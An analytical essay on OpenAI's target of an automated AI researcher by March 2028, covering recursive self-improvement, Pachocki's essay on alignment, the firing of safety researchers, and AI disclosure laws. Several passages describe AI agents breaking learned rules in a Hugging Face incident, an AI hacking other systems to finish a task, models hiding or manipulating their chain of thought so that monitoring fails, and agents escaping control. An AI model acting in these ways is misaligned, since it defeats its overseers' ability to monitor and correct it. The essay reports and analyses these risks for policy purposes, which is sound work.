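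Willison (2026) was more amused than doubtful. On the day OpenAI declared that it had met its intern target, he wrote that RSI seemed to be the company's "new AGI" and noted that OpenAI hadn't spelled out the acronym in its post. Altman had preferred a dated target to AGI partly because people couldn't agree on what AGI meant. Less than a year later, OpenAI was writing about "rapid RSI" and "aligned, full RSI" without explaining how full RSI differs from partial RSI.

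Willison accepted that the agents were useful. He guessed that spending per researcher had jumped in late July because staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were using a better model to help build the next one. That is part of a self-improvement loop, but people were still running the process.

### Objections to the goal itself

Some researchers object to racing towards automated AI research, even when a company announces that goal openly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave a one-in-three chance that the current trajectory would lead within a year to superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.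 He wants to pause progress in frontier AI algorithms, which an automated AI researcher would speed up, until security and alignment are ready.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but doesn't prioritise this because RSI and automated alignment research are more urgent. Mowshowitz objects to these priorities and would like AI to be worse at RSI and better at mathematics or, better still, medical research. He treats RSI as something companies choose to pursue rather than something that happens to them.

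OpenAI partly accepts the objection. In a September 2026 post, it wrote that its reasons for automating research don't make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that whether to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices". But it had set the March 2028 date before anyone made such a choice, and it repeated the date in the same post. Announcing a plan lets people object, but it doesn't show that they agree.

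### Whether automated researchers would make AI safer

OpenAI's main reply is that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Pachocki offers some historical support for this, pointing out that progress on safety has usually been intertwined with general progress in AI. Training models on human feedback was key to the first AI assistants, and better reasoning models made it possible to monitor an AI's written reasoning. A company that stopped improving its models might therefore miss some safety techniques.

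But automation could speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capabilities research. Suppose that each advances by one unit a month, and that each unit of capability needs one unit of safety. If automation doubles the speed of safety research and quadruples that of capabilities research, after a year they will have advanced by 24 and 48 units, leaving safety 24 units short. To prevent this gap, the company would have to hold capabilities research to half its possible speed.

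Capabilities research may well speed up more than alignment research, because its results are easier to check. A company can quickly test whether a new training method makes a model better at programming, but it is much harder to test whether the model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. By that logic, AI will probably become good at capabilities research before alignment research.

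OpenAI would also have to assign enough automated researchers to safety. This is a real concern because it gave its Superalignment team far less computing power than the team expected. The September post breaks down the agents' work by type of task but doesn't show how much of it went to safety. OpenAI says it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace. Its reply gives a good reason to use automated researchers for safety once they exist, but a much weaker reason to build them by March 2028.

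### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki published his essay on 6 September 2026, the same day OpenAI declared the intern target met. He recalled a night in 2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. They spent the night at the office, wondering how to alert people. Three years later, internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into RSI, and he worried that no one was prepared.

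The title refers to how developers make these systems. Training repeats a simple optimisation step many times using an enormous amount of computing power, and the result is too complex for anyone to describe fully. Pachocki calls the largest training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He thinks this process is so unlike human development that nobody can assume an AI will follow human principles or apply them as a human would.

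He distinguishes goal alignment, where the AI tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, where it holds good principles and applies them sensibly in unfamiliar situations or when its instructions conflict. An AI could do well on the first and badly on the second, for example by breaking into another company's computers to finish an assigned task.

Developers have two main ways to train for alignment, and Pachocki finds weaknesses in both. They can reward good behaviour during training, but the model may not carry that behaviour over to new situations. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules they had learned in other settings. Developers can also choose training data that gives the model a good character. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it may learn to distort its good-sounding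 reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Because neither method is reliable, developers have to check whether the training worked. OpenAI's main tool is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gives three reasons why the tool is becoming less reliable:

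- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise.
- They are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

He hopes to repair this partly by training monitors that can also use information about the network's internal activity. He still expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

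Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure those systems and stop rogue agents. Kahn calls this circular, because the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The argument isn't strictly circular if other developers keep going, because defenders then have to keep up with them. But it becomes much weaker if everyone slows down, as Pachocki hopes they will.

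He ends by warning that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce these standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

### Aiming for 2028 while hoping for slowdowns

These two positions are consistent if OpenAI is willing to give up the date. A company can work at the pace current rules allow while campaigning for rules that would slow everyone down. Pachocki makes a similar distinction, writing that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but that greatly accelerating AI research may not be "the right collective action", especially in the short term.

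A slowdown by OpenAI alone would be harder. Pachocki says the company will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but it also wants to remain at the frontier, and at some point it may not be able to do both. Although OpenAI has named the month in which it wants an automated researcher, the essay doesn't give a date or measurement that would trigger a slowdown, or specify how long "much longer" is.

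OpenAI had almost nineteen months left when Pachocki published the essay. If the work takes fifteen months at full speed, OpenAI could pause for almost four months and still meet the target. If it takes eighteen, a two-month pause would make OpenAI late. OpenAI hasn't said how much spare time it has, so outsiders can't tell whether the target leaves room for the slowdowns its chief scientist wants.

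A slowdown may also have less effect than it seems to. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed GPUs went to other models, whose allocation rose by 17%. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the training work it analysed, and that the total used for this work fell by only about 2%. By contrast, the temporary shutdown of OpenAI's training service in July sharply reduced this kind of computing. A voluntary slowdown might therefore have to limit a company's total research computing, not just one model. OpenAI similarly wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what companies do with the computing power that new rules free up.

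Mowshowitz thought the essay was probably the best account of the situation from inside a major AI company, but he wanted OpenAI to back it with commitments. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for RSI at OpenAI, warned against depending on every company to slow down voluntarily. The clearest commitment would be a list of conditions under which OpenAI would abandon the March 2028 date.

### Whether the targets changed anyone's forecast

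Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

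Patel called progress in mathematics "a really important update". In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that the model had solved the problem without those abilities, and that they matter less in AI research, where companies mainly care about whether a method makes models better.

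This reply is persuasive for small experiments with clear results. But although checking a finished proof takes little computing power, a company may need an expensive training run to find out whether a promising method still works on a large model. An AI could therefore be excellent at suggesting improvements and still have to wait for the computing power to test them.

Patel also cited METR's assessment of Anthropic, Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude led, and OpenAI's figures on how much its researchers spent on agents. OpenAI therefore influenced his thinking with its September measurements, not simply by naming a date. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who used AI at work every day said this was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel answered that he had long argued that models are less productive because they lack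 basic learning abilities.

Two weeks after his essay, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They disagreed about whether AI can keep improving itself mainly through better software, with a fixed amount of computing power. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that it can, while Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to fully automating AI research, after which progress will probably accelerate a lot.

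| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clune | July 2026 | 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years, 50% within five |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | About a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
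| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than a 50% chance of the same explosion before 2029; full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's forecast for automated research is earlier than OpenAI's target, so the March 2028 date would have given him little reason to expect it sooner. Erdil could believe OpenAI will meet the target and still expect full automation much later, because a system that completes research projects may not speed up progress much without more computing power. He would learn more from seeing AI research accelerate while computing power stayed the same.

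Others changed their minds about risk instead of timing. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who had been sceptical that people might lose control of AI, admitted in 2026 that researchers such as Ajeya Cotra had been right. He cited repeated evidence since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, long before it announced either target.

It makes sense that a hedged target would have little effect on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 30% chance of building an automated researcher by March 2028, and thinks it would announce the target 90% of the time if it were going to succeed and 70% of the time if it were going to fail. Hearing the announcement should raise the forecaster's estimate only to about 36%. If the 70% were 10% instead, the estimate would rise to 79%. The date may still have led some people to think about automated research for the first time, but professional forecasters already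 were.

### Whether insiders can challenge the official account

Outsiders depend on OpenAI's staff for much of what they can learn about its targets, because the company assessed its AI intern itself. Pachocki's essay shows that a senior insider can publish serious warnings on OpenAI's website, but he didn't dispute any of the company's claims about its progress. The firing of three safety researchers a few weeks later raised doubts about what less senior staff can safely say.

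The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak had studied why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. According to the letter, she also coined the term "pacing", which the July employee statement made popular.

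OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't publish the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR.

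The researchers' accounts are more detailed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, but it did not. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. Balesni said that senior people knew about his work with other companies, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

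Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have told METR something that OpenAI's rules prohibited him from sharing, even though talking to METR was his job. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", while OpenAI calls its policies clear. Dated copies of the rules from that summer would help settle this. Without those or a specific list of violations, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing ordinary confidentiality rules or punishing people for working too closely with its auditors.

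The three also denied leaking information about Astra to the press. In their letter, they agreed with Pachocki that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse. They were more worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to limit METR's access, and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's firings show the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so this conclusion isn't surprising. But the firings could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI had good reasons, because staff may not know those reasons either.

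The letter asks OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also matter for the March 2028 target. An employee who thought OpenAI had declared success too early would probably need internal task records to prove it, and would have to know whether showing them to an auditor was part of the job or could get them fired.

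## How governments have responded and what developers may have to report

A law can force a company to hand over its records, so a regulator can learn things that an employee may be afraid to reveal. But none of the main US and European rules requires developers to announce capability targets, and most of the information the rules do require goes to officials or auditors instead of the public.

### What officials can do with a target date

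An announced target date helps officials plan. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier AI, took effect in January 2026, about a year after a state senator introduced it. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. A bill on automated AI research introduced in January 2027 would take effect in about January 2028 at California's speed, two months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, or eight months after that date at New York's speed.

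OpenAI may reach its target early, late or not at all, so rules that apply once a system reaches a certain capability would be safer. Officials can then use the target date to estimate how soon they might need those rules.

A congressional committee could also ask Altman what the automated researcher will have to do, who will judge it, and what would make OpenAI give up its March 2028 target. The committee would not have known to ask about the target if OpenAI had kept it private.

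It is easier to hold companies to the promises they make alongside their targets than to the targets themselves, because a hedged target isn't a promise. For example, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. A regulator could ask for evidence that OpenAI is keeping that commitment.

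### Officials have mostly responded to incidents

No prominent official seems to have publicly questioned OpenAI about either of its target dates. Altman visited Washington around the time OpenAI published a policy blueprint in June 2026 and met the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives, according to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter. They may have asked him about the targets in private.

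Accidents have had a more obvious effect on governments than announced targets have. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that when the president's AI task force met the companies again in December, they discussed recent discoveries about the security of cryptography. It is understandable that officials respond more to accidents, which have victims, than to statements of intention, but if they wait for accidents, they will tend to write rules that address the most recent one.

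The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The White House kept the framework confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers companies' internal goals. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent that September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies urged President Trump to publish it.

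### What California and New York require

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law covers only certain causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

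A law that applied only when a company released a model would not cover an AI research intern used entirely inside the company. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring developers' published frameworks to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

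A company's agents might start running experiments overnight with nobody watching. The summary should mention this if the company's assessment found that the agents might escape its control. It wouldn't have to mention, for example, that agents now do 40% of the company's research, or that the company wants them to do all of it by 2028.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. "We aim to have an automated researcher by March 2028" isn't a statement about catastrophic risk, so the rule doesn't cover the target. It probably does cover Lehane's promise to slow or stop, and OpenAI could be penalized if its managers had secretly decided never to stop. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which one of OpenAI's heavier users of agents would spend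 on computing in less than five months at the rate the company reported in September.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state requires developers to disclose internal research goals, and measured progress towards such a goal matters under these laws only if it affects a risk assessment.

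Both states also rely heavily on what companies choose to write. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* objects that nobody verifies whether AI companies follow their own plans. It compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its income in a world without auditors, where investors would have little reason to believe the figure.

### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to report their plans. It applies extra rules to general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It may therefore have to disclose a large training run before finishing it, but not what it hopes the model will be able to do.

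The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that sign must define tiers of danger for the main systemic risks. For each risk with defined tiers, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but they have to explain their assumptions and how uncertain they are.

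This requirement is the closest that current rules come to making an announcement like OpenAI's mandatory. It is stricter in one respect, because it calls for a probability and OpenAI gave none for either date. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. But the company has to forecast danger and does not have to state what it is trying to build. "We see a 30% chance of reaching the next tier by the end of 2027" could come from a company working hard to get there or from one trying to avoid it. The forecast also goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

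An automated researcher might fall outside the Act. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and it excludes research and development before that point. Its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes isn't covered, unless the company needs those processes to provide a product. The company could argue that its customers don't use the automated researcher, but the Commission could reply that the company needs it to build the next model it sells.

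### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
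- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu reports.

It also had no deadlines until the task force's December meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies then agreed to do. By 31 December 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review whether it is complying.

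Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but as Stan points out, the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had looked at any models. The companies also say only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

The first layer may lead companies to measure how well their models do AI research, because it covers capabilities during training. However, Mascellino mentions only the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems. The companies also do not have to show the results to the government or the public.

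| Rule | Must a developer reveal an internal goal? | Must it reveal measured progress? | Who sees the most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Only if it affects an assessment of catastrophic risk | State officials |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | No | As in California | State officials |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No, but companies that sign the code forecast when they will reach the next tier of danger | Only if it affects an assessment of systemic risk | The EU's AI Office |
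| White House accord | No | No | Auditors and the company's board |

The public therefore learned more about OpenAI's plans from the company's voluntary statements than it would have from any of these rules. The rules are better for finding out what OpenAI left out of its October 2025 livestream, such as how the company would judge whether the system was safe.

### Proposals for mandatory reports

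OpenAI says it wants the law to require more. Its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) potentially the most important issue in frontier AI safety in the coming decade and notes that policymakers can't see much of it. The blueprint proposes that companies publish reports on how they assess severe risks and "responsibly track progress towards RSI", with redactions for security and trade secrets.

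Companies would also share some of their measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would check those measurements periodically. Under this plan, the public would learn how a company tracks its progress, but only CAISI and the assessors would be guaranteed to see the measurements.

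In September, OpenAI used stronger language, writing that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI". It didn't say which numbers companies should publish. Three days later, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He also wanted governments to agree on common measures of progress and on when development should slow or stop. Pachocki wanted safety policies such as the *Preparedness Framework* to become requirements that companies must meet before they continue.

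OpenAI's reporting proposals don't mention target dates. If they became law, the company could stop mentioning its March 2028 target in public and still comply. The proposals may be right to prioritize measured progress, which is harder to exaggerate than an ambition. But officials can learn from a target date how much time the company thinks they have, which they can't learn from past measurements alone.

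OpenAI's policy blueprint would eventually require CAISI to test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI took too long. According to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it is unclear what should happen if the tests suggest that a model is too dangerous.

An annotated version of the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, focuses on what the plan would need to work. The blueprint itself says policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards RSI. CAISI would have to develop these measurements before anyone could usefully report them, and it would first need money, staff and legal authority.

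OpenAI would also benefit from the new federal rules, because they would replace state laws on the same risks and give the company one set of requirements to meet. It already collects many of these statistics, and a rival that doesn't would have to start. OpenAI's interest in the rules is a reason to read the details carefully, but it doesn't make reporting a bad idea.

The Institute for Progress, another think tank, has published 23 recommendations on automated AI research. Clark summarises their seven categories. The first two are making automated research more transparent and improving the government's ability to understand and respond to it. The first depends on the second, because a quarterly report is of little use to an agency with no staff who can interpret it. Other categories include technology for verifying what AI companies are doing and preparation for international cooperation.

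Clark compares AI development to a car with an accelerator, no brake pedal and very poor instruments. Mandatory reports would give governments better information, but governments would still need the power to act on it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argues that it would criminalise AI that already exists. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

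The narrower ban would target what OpenAI hopes to do with an automated researcher, but its effect would depend on how Congress defined RSI. Agents already write a lot of the code for OpenAI's research, so a ban on any AI that helps build better AI would cover the research intern and probably ordinary programming assistants too. A ban on systems that improve AI without human direction might not cover the automated researcher, because OpenAI now says the system will work under human supervision.

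To ban the automated researcher but still allow programming assistants, Congress would have to set a limit between the two, such as how much of a project AI can do between human decisions. Inspectors would then need to know how much of the work AI was doing, so enforcing the ban would require much of the information that OpenAI proposes to report.

OpenAI and the bill's sponsors disagree less about the most extreme case, fully autonomous RSI, than about what should happen before that point. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening yet and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI's approach would let companies keep automating research while others check their safeguards, whereas a ban would require them to stop first.

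### Whether reporting should be mandatory

The best argument for requiring reports by law is that companies would have to disclose bad news as well as good. If OpenAI had to report every three months, readers would also see the quarters in which success rates fell or a project failed.

Common definitions would also let people compare companies. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays and Anthropic's estimate of how much work Claude led don't show which company has automated more. A universal rule would also be fairer to the companies, because a company that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none back.

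Reporting requirements could expose trade secrets, so SB 53 lets developers redact them from the documents they publish. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. These conditions may not limit redaction enough, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A reporting law could bar companies from redacting a few figures, such as the success rate on a standard set of tasks. A rival would learn little from those figures about how to train a better model.

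The case for secrecy is stronger when the information concerns security. Foreign spies can use a report that shows which company is ahead to decide whose models to steal, and attackers can use a detailed account of weak safeguards. Companies could give the details to CAISI and publish rounded figures a few months later. But the public would then have to trust officials to react sensibly to information it couldn't see. ARI made a similar complaint about the confidential White House framework.

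Companies might also manipulate any number that the law makes important, raising it to impress investors or lowering it to avoid restrictions. If a law restricted companies whose agents worked for more than two workdays per human workday, OpenAI, at 3.1, could escape the restriction by making its agents twice as fast, which would lower the figure to 1.55 for the same work. Regulators could make manipulation harder by using several measures and letting an outside assessor choose the test tasks, but they would have to keep changing the tests as the models improved.

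I think the most difficult objection is Redwood Research's worry that companies would say less. If a regulator fined OpenAI for missing its March 2028 target, no sensible company would announce another date. Even a rule that only required companies to disclose their internal forecasts might discourage managers from writing down that a project has a 20% chance of success. Lawmakers could protect honest forecasts that turn out wrong, much as SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith. They could also require companies to report on a fixed schedule, so that they couldn't stay silent. Neither measure would stop managers from discussing their doubts only in person.

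It is less clear how reporting would affect competition. OpenAI argues that a lack of shared measurements could increase the pressure on companies to race. But if accurate figures showed that the race was close, rivals might race harder. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by having companies report some figures only to regulators, although companies that want to slow down together would then have less evidence about each other.

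### What a useful report would look like

The table shows a quarterly report that a company with OpenAI's March 2028 target might publish. All the numbers in the middle column are invented. The last column shows what OpenAI had said publicly by September 2026.

| Part of the report | Example | What OpenAI had published |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | The same target |
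| Criterion | Completes 10 of 20 research projects that would each take three people three months, with at most five hours of human help per project | A general description, but no test |
| Evidence | Completed 3 of 20 this quarter and 1 of 20 last quarter; most failures came from misreading experimental results | Agent use, spending, experiments and success rates on shorter tasks |
| Confidence | 35% by March 2028, down from 45% last quarter; 60% by March 2029 | "Strong progress", but no probability |
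| Safeguards | Monitors missed 5 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage; agents may not start large training runs alone until this falls to 1 | A promise to slow or stop if the risk is unacceptable |
| Outside reviewer | Repeated the tests and counted 2 successes, not 3, because one project reused a published result | None for the intern target |

The criterion and the evidence use the same unit, so readers can see how far the company has to go. But a rise from one success to three in 20 projects is small enough that it could easily be luck. Several quarters of results would be much more informative.

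The hypothetical company became less confident even though its system completed more projects, possibly because it had expected six successes. A company that published only the evidence would seem to be doing well, but it would have to explain why it was behind if it also published its forecast.

Reporting probabilities regularly also solves much of the problem with hedges because probabilities, unlike "We may totally fail," can be scored for accuracy. A common score is the average squared error, where zero is perfect. Suppose a company gives its target a 45%, 35%, 20% and 10% chance in four successive reports, and then misses it. Its forecasts score 0.09. A company that said 50% every time would score 0.25, and one that said 90% every time would score 0.81.

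The safeguards row links the target to a condition for the company restricting its agents. A reader can then check whether the company did so when the monitors performed badly, instead of relying on a general promise. The row wouldn't show whether the planted attempts resembled real ones, so the reviewer would have to examine the test as well as the result.

An outside review need not be very expensive. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Two such reviews a year at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take about 330 person-weeks, or roughly seven people working full-time. Hiring these reviewers may be harder than paying them, because they would have to understand frontier research and not want a job at one of the companies.

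Companies can publish something like this without waiting for Congress. OpenAI has said it will continue to be open about its progress towards RSI even if no law requires it. The accord requires the six companies to hire external auditors by 31 December, and the companies could ask those auditors to check a public report on automated research.
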